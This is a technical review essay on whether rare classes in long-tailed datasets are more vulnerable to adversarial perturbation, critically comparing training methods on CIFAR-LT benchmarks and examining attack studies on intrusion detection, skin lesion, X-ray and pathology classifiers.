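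If so, difficulty and imbalance are compatible explanations. A class suffers most from being outnumbered when the larger classes resemble it, as in the model of two bell-shaped classes. A dataset's overall imbalance ratio doesn't reflect this, because it compares the sizes of the largest and smallest classes even if no network would confuse them.

The experiment is less informative about the rare classes, because two things change at once. Trucks have about 1,400 images in the small balanced set and 100 in CIFAR-10-LT, so the number of truck images and their ratio to other classes both differ. Separating the two effects would require a fourth dataset with 100 images in every class.

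Wu and colleagues also varied the imbalance ratio of CIFAR-10-LT while keeping 5,000 aeroplanes. The last column is again calculated.

| Imbalance ratio | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.45% | 35.51% | 45% |
| 20 | 74.09% | 32.02% | 43% |
| 50 | 62.33% | 28.15% | 45% |
| 100 | 56.72% | 25.97% | 46% |

Accuracy falls steadily both with and without attack, but the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack hardly changes. This is consistent with a shifted decision boundary, which makes common classes harder to attack and rare ones easier. It would be hard to explain if imbalance made all classes easier to attack, although an average over ten classes can't show which became easier to attack and which became harder.

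### Rebalancing without new images

For rare classes, the most useful evidence is an experiment that changed the ratio between classes without adding new rare images. Cho and colleagues built a balanced training set from CIFAR-100-LT for their self-distillation method. They discarded images from the larger classes and repeated images from the smaller ones until each class had 250. The rarest class still had only 50 different images, each appearing five times. The table compares standard adversarial training on this set with two methods trained on all of CIFAR-100-LT.

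| Training | All classes: clean, under PGD | Rarest ten: clean, under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all images | 42.7%, 17.3% | 20.4%, 7.7% |
| Balanced softmax, all images | 45.4%, 18.0% | 33.1%, 12.4% |
| Standard, rebalanced set | 35.7%, 14.9% | 34.6%, 14.1% |

Rebalancing the training set by discarding images from common classes raised robust accuracy in the ten rarest classes from 7.7% to 14.1%. The rare classes gained no new data, so scarcity can't explain the 6.4 points of lost accuracy that they recovered. Discarding images also lowered the network's overall accuracy, as expected if every class benefits from more data.

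The smaller advantage over balanced softmax, 14.1% against 12.4%, is much weaker evidence. It amounts to 17 of 1,000 test images, which could be chance. Cho and colleagues also trained for 30 passes on the rebalanced set but 100 with balanced softmax, and longer training seems to harm rare classes. When they doubled the training with balanced softmax to 200 passes, robust accuracy in the rarest ten classes fell from 12.4% to 9.7%. Part of the rebalanced set's advantage may therefore come from stopping early, and so may some of the larger gain over standard training.

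After rebalancing, the rarest ten classes did almost as well as the average class, and 41% of their correct answers survived perturbation, compared with 42% overall. But these ten classes might be easier than average, in which case scarcity would have lowered their results to near the average. Their accuracy on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 would show whether they are easier. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a class's intrinsic difficulty matters as well as its number of images, but leave its effect to future work.

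Their results at other imbalance ratios suggest that scarcity does matter. Under balanced softmax, which is meant to remove the effect of the ratio, robust accuracy in the rarest ten classes fell as the smallest class shrank:

| Images in smallest class | Clean accuracy, rarest ten | Under PGD, rarest ten | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.3% | 18.2% | 43% |
| 50 | 33.1% | 12.4% | 37% |
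| 25 | 30.7% | 10.4% | 34% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 4.2% | 41% |

Fewer images made these classes much harder to recognise, but correct answers did not become steadily easier to overturn. The last share is based on only 103 correct answers, so noise could hide a modest trend. The ratio also rose from 5 to 50, and balanced softmax may not have cancelled all the effects of that increase.

### Network traffic

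Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this outside images in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. An intrusion detector classifies records of network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of intrusion. Their dataset has about 1.2 million records in 12 classes, and each record has 30 features, such as packet counts and timing. They trained two neural networks and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), all without adversarial training. They then perturbed the features by up to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations, using a single gradient step or 40 steps of PGD.

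Without an attack, class frequency predicted accuracy only for very rare classes. All three models had F1 scores of at least 0.965 on each of the ten classes with more than 4,000 test records. On "UDP flood", which had 142 test records, the neural networks scored 0.34 and 0.52. The random forest scored 0.97 on it, so the class was not too small to learn.

The rarest class, ARP spoofing, had one test record and F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.10 in the neural networks. The networks must have detected that record, because otherwise the scores would be zero. The lower score reflects about 47 false alarms and does not show whether the class is easy to attack.

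Class frequency was a poor predictor of how much F1 scores fell under attack. With the single-step attack at the largest perturbation budget, benign traffic lost the most in both neural networks, falling from a nearly perfect score to about 0.2, even though it is the second most common class, with 66,299 test records. Password-guessing intrusions had only 7,418 test records, but their score barely changed. Port scans, the most common class, belong to a group of reconnaissance intrusions with losses in between.

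Raj and colleagues nevertheless conclude that imbalance worsens vulnerability, because the two rarest classes became undetectable in many of the attacks. The neural networks were already poor at detecting these classes, and F1 scores exaggerate the additional loss. If an attack made the network label 1% of benign records as UDP floods, the 663 false alarms would cut that class's F1 score to at most 0.30, even if the network still detected every real UDP flood. Measuring how often attacks change correct classifications in each class would avoid this problem.

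They also give each class a robustness score, which they call CLEVER after an established estimate of the margin. They compute it as the average distance between records of the same class, so it does not measure how close the other classes are. They treat compact classes as the fragile ones, whereas in the model of Xu and colleagues the compact class is the easier of the two.

The training method may explain why benign traffic was affected most. Raj and colleagues repeated records from the smaller classes and also weighted each class's loss in inverse proportion to its frequency. Together, these corrections could have pushed the decision boundary well into the region of benign traffic, shrinking its margins just as an uncorrected imbalance shrinks those of a rare class. Training the same networks without either correction would test this.

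## What training methods do for rare classes under attack

Adversarial training is the standard defence, but it can leave a rare class with lower robust accuracy than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10-LT with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Over all classes, adversarial training still did better across the imbalance ratios they tried.

The small budget matters because an ordinary network gets nothing right under attack at 8/255. At 2/255 it still gets some answers right, and it probably gets more right than an adversarially trained network before the attack. At a ratio of 50, Cho and colleagues' adversarially trained network recognised only about one truck in eight before any attack, so its robust accuracy on trucks could not exceed 13%. An ordinary network that recognised half of the trucks could lose three-quarters of its correct answers and still have roughly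 13% accuracy. Adversarial training may therefore make correct answers on a rare class harder to overturn, but leave far fewer of them.

More elaborate versions of adversarial training don't solve the problem. One of them, AWP, perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. On CIFAR-10-LT at 8/255, it raised robust accuracy over all classes from 29.3% to 32.4%, but robust accuracy on trucks fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. Two other variants, TRADES and MART, also stayed below 1% on trucks.

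### RoBal and its most useful part

RoBal, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes standard adversarial training in four ways. It uses class scores that depend only on angles, $s\cos\theta_i$, where $s$ is a fixed scale, so common classes gain nothing from their longer weight vectors. During training it adds an offset of $\tau_b\log n_i$ to the score of each class, as balanced softmax does. It also subtracts a margin from the cosine of the true class,

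$$m_i = \frac{\tau_m}{s}\log\frac{n_i}{n_{\min}} + m_0,$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class. The last change is a penalty taken from TRADES, which grows as the network's probabilities for an attacked image move away from those for the unaltered one.

The margin is larger for common classes because balanced softmax is too lenient with them. With RoBal's settings for CIFAR-10-LT and the offset alone, an aeroplane image's aeroplane score can be 5.9 below its truck score and give the same loss as a tie without the offset. The margin reduces this allowance to 3.7. For a truck image to give that loss, its truck score has to exceed its aeroplane score by 6.9.

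These changes mainly address the class ratio. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) added them one at a time on CIFAR-10-LT, at a ratio of 50, to find out which ones matter. The figures cover all ten classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 54.91% | 28.05% | 26.75% | 21 |
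| With balanced softmax | 70.21% | 31.91% | 29.48% | 21 |
| And normalised scores | 71.99% | 34.73% | 28.43% | 22 |
| And the TRADES penalty | 69.31% | 34.87% | 28.64% | 39 |
| And class margins (full RoBal) | 70.34% | 35.93% | 29.54% | 39 |

Balanced softmax accounts for nearly all of RoBal's improvement under AutoAttack. RoBal's other three parts add four points under PGD and almost nothing under AutoAttack, and they nearly double the training time. Yue and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the normalised scores, which shrink the gradients that PGD follows. RoBal's results under PGD are therefore probably too high, including those for rare classes.

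Yue and colleagues also found a mistake in RoBal's published code. In the RoBal paper, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is divided by ten at the 60th pass through the data and again at the 70th. The code instead divides it by ten at every pass after the 60th, so the network soon stops changing. This hid robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. When Yue and colleagues used the schedule from the paper, RoBal's robust accuracy declined steadily after the first drop in the learning rate.

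### Stronger training attacks on rare classes

According to Cho and colleagues, REAT, a 2023 method by Li, Xu and Zhang, weights the classes differently when it generates perturbed training images and spreads the features of rare classes over a larger region. The weights address the class ratio, and the larger region might also help with scarcity, because features from a few images cover too little of the variety in a class.

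RobustLT, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, gives each class its own perturbation budget. If $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, the budget during training is

$$\epsilon_y = \epsilon\left[(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\text{average of }\sqrt{\log K}\text{ over all training images}}\right].$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the budgets differ, and their average over all images remains ε. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one of the values Zhang and colleagues tried, the training attack on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50 could perturb aeroplane images by 4/255, car images by 8/255 and truck images by about 16/255. The larger budget for trucks moves the boundary back towards the common classes. The method also raises every budget gradually from zero, because sudden changes in the perturbed images between steps loosen the theoretical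 limit on the final error.

RobustLT can be added to other methods. The table gives results for a large network, WideResNet-28-10. "Rarer classes" means the 80 classes of CIFAR-100-LT with the fewest images, though some of these classes have more than 300 images. The last column shows the best result from three alternative additions, UDR, CFA and DAFA.

| Base method | CIFAR-10-LT (50), all classes, AutoAttack: without, with RobustLT | CIFAR-100-LT (10), rarer classes, PGD: without, with RobustLT | Same classes with best rival |
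|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 26.2%, 27.5% | 13.3%, 16.3% | 15.4% |
| RoBal | 28.9%, 31.0% | 15.3%, 19.5% | 18.3% |
| REAT | 27.1%, 30.0% | 14.5%, 18.1% | 17.3% |
| Balanced softmax with augmentation | 34.6%, 37.5% | 18.8%, 23.3% | 22.5% |
| TAET | 27.9%, 29.6% | 13.2%, 18.0% | 16.7% |

The gains are consistent, but the competing methods achieve 70% to 80% of the improvement on the rarer classes, even though CFA and DAFA target differences in difficulty between classes of equal size and UDR is a general method. Setting the budgets by class size seems to add only about one percentage point. Robust accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues made $\alpha$ too large, and the method helped less on a smaller network.

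### More varied training images

Correcting for the class ratio adds no new information about a rare class. Data augmentation is meant to make up for the shortage by altering the training images, for example by rotating them, changing their colours or covering part of them. The training attack then perturbs the altered images, since altering them after the attack would partly destroy the perturbation.

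Yue and colleagues added seven kinds of augmentation to adversarial training with balanced softmax. All seven reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10-LT and raised accuracy under AutoAttack. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations from a list of 14, raised accuracy the most, from 31.8% to 34.2%. Earlier studies of balanced data had found no such benefit from augmentation alone, though Li and Spratling reported one in 2023.

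They then tested whether variety was the reason. Of the 14 alterations, only changing the contrast improved robust accuracy when used alone, and three made it clearly worse. But robust accuracy rose as they used more kinds of alteration. Even adding the three harmful ones to the other 11 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.1% to 34.2%. The alterations' individual effects don't easily explain this, so the experiment supports their view that variety matters. But it measures only the average over all classes, so it can't show that variety makes up for scarcity in the rare classes.

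Results reported separately for rare classes are consistent with this. In Yue and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10-LT, the largest gains are in the five rarest classes, from dogs to trucks. Cho and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-100-LT and found that RandAugment raised accuracy under PGD attack in the ten rarest classes from 12.4% to 16.8%. RandAugment didn't help RoBal, whose accuracy in those classes stayed at about 8%.

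The best-known result in this work is a gain of 6.66 percentage points over RoBal, averaged over all ten classes of CIFAR-10-LT. On the large network WideResNet-34-10, balanced softmax with AutoAugment, which uses combinations of image alterations found by an automated search, had an accuracy of 37.15% under AutoAttack, against 30.49% for RoBal. Augmentation explains only part of the gain, since balanced softmax without it already reached 32.80%. RoBal was also at a disadvantage because it kept its original training settings. On a smaller network, better settings raised RoBal from 29.54% to 31.61%, almost the same as balanced softmax alone.

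### A teacher trained on equal classes

Self-distillation, the method of Cho and colleagues, starts from the rebalanced training set, with repeated rare images and fewer common ones, that raised robust accuracy in the rarest classes but lowered it overall. It tries to keep the first effect without the second, in two steps:

1. Train a network on this set with standard adversarial training. This is the teacher.
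2. Train a new network of the same design, the student, on all the original images. Its loss combines balanced softmax with a penalty for differing from the teacher. The penalty compares the student's output for the perturbed image with the teacher's output for the unaltered one.

Only the student is used after training. It learns from all the images of common classes that were left out of the teacher's training set. The teacher corrects for the class ratio because its own training gave all classes equal weight. The method may also ease scarcity a little. For each picture of a car, the teacher supplies a probability that it is a truck, so the student gets some information about trucks from images of other classes.

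The teacher's balanced training seems to be what matters. Cho and colleagues also tried teachers trained with RoBal, REAT and balanced softmax, but these produced worse students than the balanced teacher did, despite being more accurate overall. Giving the teacher more influence also helped. On CIFAR-100-LT, raising the penalty weight from the lowest value tested to the highest increased robust accuracy in the rarest ten classes from 11.4% to 18.0%, while clean accuracy over all classes barely changed.

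The repeated images aren't necessary for training the teacher. The student's robust accuracy in the ten rarest classes was still 14.9% when the teacher was trained on 50 images of each class and the penalty had its highest weight.

### The methods compared

Cho and colleagues tested four of these methods against the same attack, PGD at 8/255. They used AutoAttack only for the average over all classes. "Rarest" means trucks in CIFAR-10-LT, the last ten classes in CIFAR-100-LT and the last 20 in Tiny-ImageNet-LT.

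| Benchmark (ratio) | Training | All classes: clean, PGD, AutoAttack | Rarest: clean, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT (50) | RoBal | 70.5%, 35.3%, 28.8% | 70.4%, 33.1% |
| | REAT | 68.3%, 36.0%, 32.5% | 69.5%, 29.1% |
| | Balanced softmax | 68.4%, 35.9%, 32.3% | 63.2%, 22.0% |
| | Self-distillation | 70.8%, 38.9%, 34.3% | 73.8%, 36.9% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (10) | RoBal | 44.3%, 19.7%, 16.8% | 18.4%, 8.0% |
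| | REAT | 45.7%, 18.2%, 15.8% | 32.2%, 11.4% |
| | Balanced softmax | 45.4%, 18.0%, 15.7% | 33.1%, 12.4% |
| | Balanced softmax with RandAugment | 48.4%, 22.2%, 18.6% | 34.7%, 16.8% |
| | Self-distillation | 46.1%, 22.4%, 18.7% | 38.9%, 17.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT (10) | RoBal | 35.3%, 14.0%, 10.4% | 15.0%, 4.4% |
| | REAT | 38.4%, 15.3%, 12.0% | 33.0%, 12.6% |
| | Balanced softmax | 38.4%, 15.4%, 11.9% | 30.8%, 13.0% |
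| | Self-distillation | 38.4%, 17.0%, 12.6% | 36.6%, 16.0% |

All four methods greatly improve accuracy on trucks under attack, which was 1.0% with standard adversarial training. Part of the gain comes from recognising more trucks when there is no attack, but correct answers also become harder to overturn. With balanced softmax, 35% of them stay correct under attack, and with self-distillation 50% do, compared with 8% after standard adversarial training.

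RoBal comes second on trucks but last on the rarest classes of the other two benchmarks, where it does no better than standard adversarial training. Its 33.1% on trucks may overstate its robustness, because its accuracy over all classes drops from 35.3% under PGD to 28.8% under AutoAttack. If accuracy on trucks fell in the same proportion, RoBal would score about 27% and self-distillation about 33%.

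Self-distillation performs best on all three benchmarks, though sometimes by a small margin. Its advantage over RoBal on trucks is 38 of 1,000 test images, which could be chance. On CIFAR-100-LT, its advantage over balanced softmax with RandAugment is 11 of 1,000. Combining self-distillation with augmentation further raised overall accuracy, but accuracy on the rarest ten classes stayed at 17% to 18%. Both methods may compensate for the same lack of variety.

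These figures come from the point in training with the highest robust accuracy over all classes. Robust accuracy on rare classes depends heavily on stopping there. By the end of training, robust accuracy on trucks had fallen from 33.1% to 15.9% for RoBal and from 22.0% to 8.7% for balanced softmax, but only from 36.9% to 36.2% for self-distillation. The 20.3-point gain that Cho and colleagues report is the gap between self-distillation and RoBal at the end of training. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, however, self-distillation also fell sharply, from 33.7% to 12.7%.

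### What common classes lose

Moving the boundary away from a rare class should reduce accuracy on the common ones, but these experiments show no such loss on average. Robust accuracy under PGD on the other nine classes of CIFAR-10-LT was 32.4% with standard adversarial training, 37.4% with balanced softmax and 39.1% with self-distillation, calculated from Cho and colleagues' figures. Most of those nine classes have far fewer images than the aeroplane class, so they gain from the correction too, and their gains can hide losses in the most common class or two.

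Cho and colleagues break down results by class size only in a plot for CIFAR-100-LT, which puts the classes in ten groups. Self-distillation had the highest robust accuracy in every group except the most common one. RoBal was strong in that group and weakest in the rarest. Any loss from self-distillation therefore seems to fall on a small number of very common classes.

Correcting for class size does little for classes that are hard for other reasons. In Yue and colleagues' results, cats remained the class with the lowest robust accuracy, although the training set had more than 13 times as many images of cats as of trucks.

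### Keeping classes apart

MCAT, which Xian and colleagues published in May 2026, builds on their view that the weight vectors of rare classes lie too close together and that training attacks push rare features into regions with no real data. It adds a penalty to adversarial training that spreads the weight vectors evenly. It also changes the quantity that the training attack tries to maximise, to

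$$\text{loss} - \lambda \times \text{distance of the features from those of real examples}.$$

This is the distance used to measure how far features drift, so the attack now tends to produce perturbed images whose features still resemble their class. Tests of the finished network use ordinary PGD and AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, Xian and colleagues report that rare-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.1% to 15.8% with the changed attack, to 14.9% with the evenly spread vectors, and to 20.0% with both. Their version of self-distillation reached 16.1%. Taken at face value, these results make MCAT the best method for rare classes under severe imbalance.

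There are reasons to doubt the figures. Accuracy under AutoAttack for all classes at this ratio is 34.6% in one table and 31.5% in another. Xian and colleagues also report a clean accuracy of 62.3% but a balanced accuracy of 51.8%, and these two measures must be equal on a test set with the same number of images in every class. They describe thinning only the training images, so either they also thinned the test images or the results contain an error. The two parts also have an odd effect on clean accuracy, raising it by 0.2 and 0.4 points separately but by 6.2 together.

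MCAT's theoretical guarantee doesn't support the method, because its proof adds the distance penalty that the method subtracts. With the correct sign, the error bound gets looser as the penalty grows, the opposite of what the theorem states. MCAT might still work, but it needs an independent test.

### Higher ratios and smaller classes

Cho and colleagues repeated their comparison on CIFAR-100-LT at several imbalance ratios. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD in the rarest ten classes.

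| Ratio | Images in each of these classes | RoBal | REAT | Balanced softmax | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 to 116 | 11.9% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 50 to 62 | 8.0% | 11.4% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 25 to 33 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| 50 | 10 to 14 | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Every method fails on classes with only 10 to 14 training images. On these classes, self-distillation correctly classifies only 10 more of 1,000 attacked test images than balanced softmax, and it recognises just 14.8% of unaltered ones. A balanced teacher model can transfer little about a class if its examples of that class are the same ten images repeated many times.

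Augmentation still helps on CIFAR-10-LT, at least on average. Yue and colleagues found that RandAugment raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and by 2.0 points at a ratio of 100. Even with augmentation, accuracy fell from 40.6% to 30.0% between those two ratios.

### A class with a hundred real examples

The truck class in CIFAR-10-LT, which has 100 training images, is the most direct test. Self-distillation raised its robust accuracy from 1.0% to 36.9%. Tian and colleagues reached 66.8% with standard adversarial training and all 5,000 truck images. Self-distillation, the best remedy, therefore closes roughly half of the gap, or slightly more, though the networks differ. Trucks are an easy class, and a harder one might do much worse with the same number of images.

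In CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 5, the ten rarest classes have 100 to 116 training images each, so their average accuracy doesn't depend on a single class. A network trained with self-distillation correctly classified 20.9% of the attacked images from these classes, close to its average of 24.1% over all hundred classes. Rarity made little difference here, but accuracy under attack was low overall.

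Both results also depend on having plenty of other images to decide when to stop training. Someone with only a hundred real examples might set aside 20 for this. An estimate of robust accuracy from 20 images is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, which is far too much to detect the decline that robust overfitting causes.

Synthetic images could supply some of the missing variety, and Xian and colleagues cite work that generates them for rare classes in ordinary training. A generator trained only on the same hundred photographs would add little new information, so it would also have to learn from a larger collection, as a network pretrained on other images does. Researchers would still need to test any gain under attack.

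Existing training methods can largely stop a class with a hundred images from doing worse under attack than other classes. However, none has been shown to make a model classify images from such a class correctly more than half the time under an 8/255 attack.

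## Rare cancer subtypes in medical images

Nearly all the evidence so far that rare classes are more vulnerable to adversarial perturbation comes from photographs of animals and vehicles, but researchers in medical imaging often assume that the same is true of rare diseases. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduce their subject in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* by stating that scarce and imbalanced data increase the risk of adversarial manipulation, but they don't support the statement there with a comparison of rare and common classes.

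Medical classifiers are fragile on average. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites accuracies under attack of 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI scans. The perturbation budget was 0.004, or about one of the 255 steps in a pixel's range. These averages don't separate rare cancers from common ones.

### Changing one pixel in a picture of skin

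The nearest direct evidence comes from Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*. They attacked a network trained on HAM10000 and counted the successes in each of its seven classes. Unlike PGD, their attack changes a single pixel, by any amount, and uses only the network's outputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 842 billion such changes, so the attacker searches by trial and selection:

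1. Pick 100 changes at random, each consisting of a position and a colour.
2. Create 100 new changes. Each starts from one existing change and adds half the difference between two others.
3. Compare each new change with an old one, and keep whichever lowers the network's confidence in the true class more.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the predicted class changes.

The search tries only about 10,000 changes, so it may miss a pixel change that would fool the network. Tsai and colleagues ran 100 attacks per class. The fourth column below is an estimate of how many test images the network classified correctly, given that a fifth of the images were used for testing.

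| Class | Images | Clean accuracy | Correct test images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moles | 6,705 | 95% | 1,274 | 4% |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 56% | 125 | 16% |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 61% | 134 | 41% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 74% | 76 | 32% |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | 62% | 41 | 41% |
| Vascular lesions | 142 | 75% | 21 | 10% |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 35% | 8 | 80% |

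Dermatofibroma, the rarest class, was by far the easiest to attack. But vascular lesions, with only 27 more images, were harder to attack than any class except moles. Attack success correlated more strongly with low clean accuracy (rank correlation 0.77) than with small class size (0.58), though seven classes are too few to establish either relationship.

Dermatofibroma is also benign, so the most vulnerable class in this experiment is not a cancer. The attack succeeded on only 16% of melanomas.

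### Eight dermatofibromas

Tsai and colleagues don't say whether they excluded skin images that the network had already misclassified. They count an attack as successful if the resulting label differs from the original one. The network missed 44% of melanomas without an attack, so if they had attacked random test images and counted existing errors as successes, the success rate for melanoma would have been at least about 44%, but it was 16%. They therefore probably attacked only correctly classified images or used images from the training set.

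Either possibility weakens the result for dermatofibroma. The network classified only about eight test dermatofibromas correctly, so 100 attacks on test images would have used each one about a dozen times. Repeated attacks measure how reliably the search works on those eight images, not how vulnerable the class is. If six of the eight were vulnerable, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 41% to 93%, and its lower end matches the rate for benign keratosis. If the attacks used training images instead, more were available, but the network had already learned from them.

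The gap between the two rarest classes is less likely to be due to chance. If two of the 21 correctly classified images of vascular lesions were vulnerable, the interval would be 3% to 29%, well below the interval for dermatofibroma.

Low clean accuracy could explain much of dermatofibroma's vulnerability. If the reach of the attack is set to match the results for benign keratosis, the bell-curve calculation that worked for CIFAR-10-LT predicts a success rate of 56%, which is within the interval for dermatofibroma. If the reach is set to match the results for moles, the calculation predicts 29%, which is below the interval. The experiment therefore can't show whether dermatofibromas are easier to attack than their clean accuracy implies.

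### Which class turned into which

The new labels help to explain what happened to the dermatofibromas.

| Original class | Successes in 100 attacks | New class |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | 80 | Basal cell carcinoma 57, mole 18, actinic keratosis 3, benign keratosis 2 |
| Benign keratosis | 41 | Mole 18, basal cell carcinoma 9, melanoma 8, actinic keratosis 5, dermatofibroma 1 |
| Actinic keratosis | 41 | Basal cell carcinoma 24, benign keratosis 10, dermatofibroma 4, melanoma 3 |
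| Basal cell carcinoma | 32 | Mole 12, benign keratosis 7, actinic keratosis 6, dermatofibroma 4, melanoma 3 |
| Melanoma | 16 | Mole 11, benign keratosis 4, basal cell carcinoma 1 |
| Vascular lesion | 10 | Mole 9, basal cell carcinoma 1 |
| Mole | 4 | Benign keratosis 3, basal cell carcinoma 1 |

Only nine of the 224 successful attacks caused the model to predict dermatofibroma, and none caused it to predict a vascular lesion. This is consistent with a decision boundary shifted towards the rare classes.

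However, after perturbation, the classifier mistook most dermatofibromas for basal cell carcinomas, not moles. Moles outnumber dermatofibromas 58 to one, while basal cell carcinomas outnumber them only 4.5 to one. If the class ratio alone determined the result, moles would have been the most common wrong label. The resemblance between dermatofibromas and basal cell carcinomas probably matters more here, as resemblance does for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10.

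Tsai and colleagues also report that attacks changed the label of a skin image from normal to diseased more easily than the reverse, with 83 cases against 61. They count moles, benign keratoses and dermatofibromas as normal and the other four classes as diseased, including vascular lesions, most of which are benign. The finding depends on dermatofibroma, which accounted for 60 of the 83 cases. Without the attacks on that class, 12% of attacks on normal images produced a diseased label, compared with 15% in the other direction.

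Their other collections support the finding better. A one-pixel attack changed the classification of 64% of healthy chest X-rays to pneumonia, but changed no pneumonia X-rays to healthy. On retinal scans, it changed 62% of healthy images to a disease class, but at most 3% of the images of any disease to healthy. On X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, the figures were 21% and at most 4%. Part of the gap in the last two collections comes from the design of the test, because an attack on a healthy image could produce any disease label, while an attack on a diseased image had to produce the healthy label.

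Healthy images were the easiest to change in both the pneumonia collection and the retinal scans. They were the smaller class in the first, at 27% of images, and the largest in the second, at 47%, so rarity doesn't explain this pattern.

In a fifth collection, of chest X-rays that could show several diseases at once, the attack changed the labels of 85% to 95% of images in every group tested. Tsai and colleagues used only the five most common of 247 label combinations, because most of the others had fewer than 100 images. The collection therefore can't show how vulnerable rare conditions are to the attack.

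### Three subtypes of kidney cancer

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, used PGD on microscope slides of clear cell, papillary and chromophobe kidney cancer, the last being the rarest of the three subtypes. They trained networks on slides from 897 patients in a public American collection and tested them on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. They compared a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. They also tried to distinguish two subtypes of stomach cancer.

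The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which give the probability that the network scores a true case higher than a false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network that ranks every pair wrongly gets 0. The three perturbation budgets were 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015 of the pixel range.

| Cancer and network | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
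| Kidney, convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, convolutional, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, convolutional | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, convolutional, adversarial training | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |

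The largest of these budgets is about a twentieth of the usual 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half the step between adjacent values in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so rounding could erase the perturbation when the altered image is saved. An attacker might therefore need access to the software that prepares images for the network.

The AUROC values for kidney cancer are averages over the three subtypes, which can hide a complete failure on a rare one. *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 chromophobe slides out of 918 in the same American collection. If the Aachen patients included a similar share, and the attack reversed every ranking that involved a chromophobe patient but no others, the average would still be about 0.78.

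The convolutional network's fall to 0.429 is too large to come from chromophobe cases alone, so it must also have failed on the common subtypes. The transformer's fall to 0.827 could come entirely from chromophobe cases, or the loss could be equal in all three subtypes. For stomach cancer, the convolutional network's AUROC of 0.000 is the lowest possible, so comparing subtypes would require a weaker attack.

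Results by subtype would also be hard to interpret, because chromophobe was as common as the other two subtypes among the training tiles. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues cut each slide into small square tiles, kept 100 at random and gave each tile the label of its slide. They then discarded tiles from the larger classes until all three had the same number. On Liu and colleagues' counts, the chromophobe tiles would come from about 90 slides, and an equal number of clear cell tiles from more than 500. Tiles from one tumour resemble each other, so even with balanced classes the network would see much less variety in the rare subtype.

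The transformer's advantage may matter for rare subtypes. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that its features kept the three subtypes farther apart and grouped each one more tightly than the convolutional network's did. Images in a class with more space around it should be harder to push across a boundary, however few examples the class has. But the advantage nearly disappeared at a perturbation budget of 0.1, where PGD succeeded on 61% of tiles with the transformer and 64% with the convolutional network.

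### Attacks on pathology foundation models

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of slides but not for any particular task. One part of the model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a single description of the slide. A hospital then needs to train only a small classifier on these descriptions, which takes relatively few cases. This might help with rare subtypes, because the foundation model has already learned much about what tissue looks like.

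Liu and colleagues attacked three foundation models for pathology slides, CHIEF, TITAN and PRISM. Their attacker can inspect the foundation model but doesn't know the diagnosis, the task or the small classifier, so the attack makes the model's representation of the slide as different as possible from the original. It changes pixel values by up to 4/255 in one randomly chosen patch, which covers about 0.1% of the slide.

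The table shows accuracy without an attack and under the most damaging of four attack methods.

| Task | Classes | Imbalance ratio | CHIEF | TITAN | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer subtype | 2 | 1.0 | 93.1%, 91.6% | 96.2%, 80.9% | 93.1%, 54.5% |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 3 | 6.0 | 96.4%, 92.8% | 94.5%, 79.1% | 90.0%, 44.4% |
| Brain tumour type | 12 | 26 | 90.6%, 85.8% | 95.9%, 66.6% | 89.9%, 28.3% |

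The largest loss, 62 percentage points for PRISM on brain tumours, is far greater than the 20% that the paper's abstract gives as the worst case.

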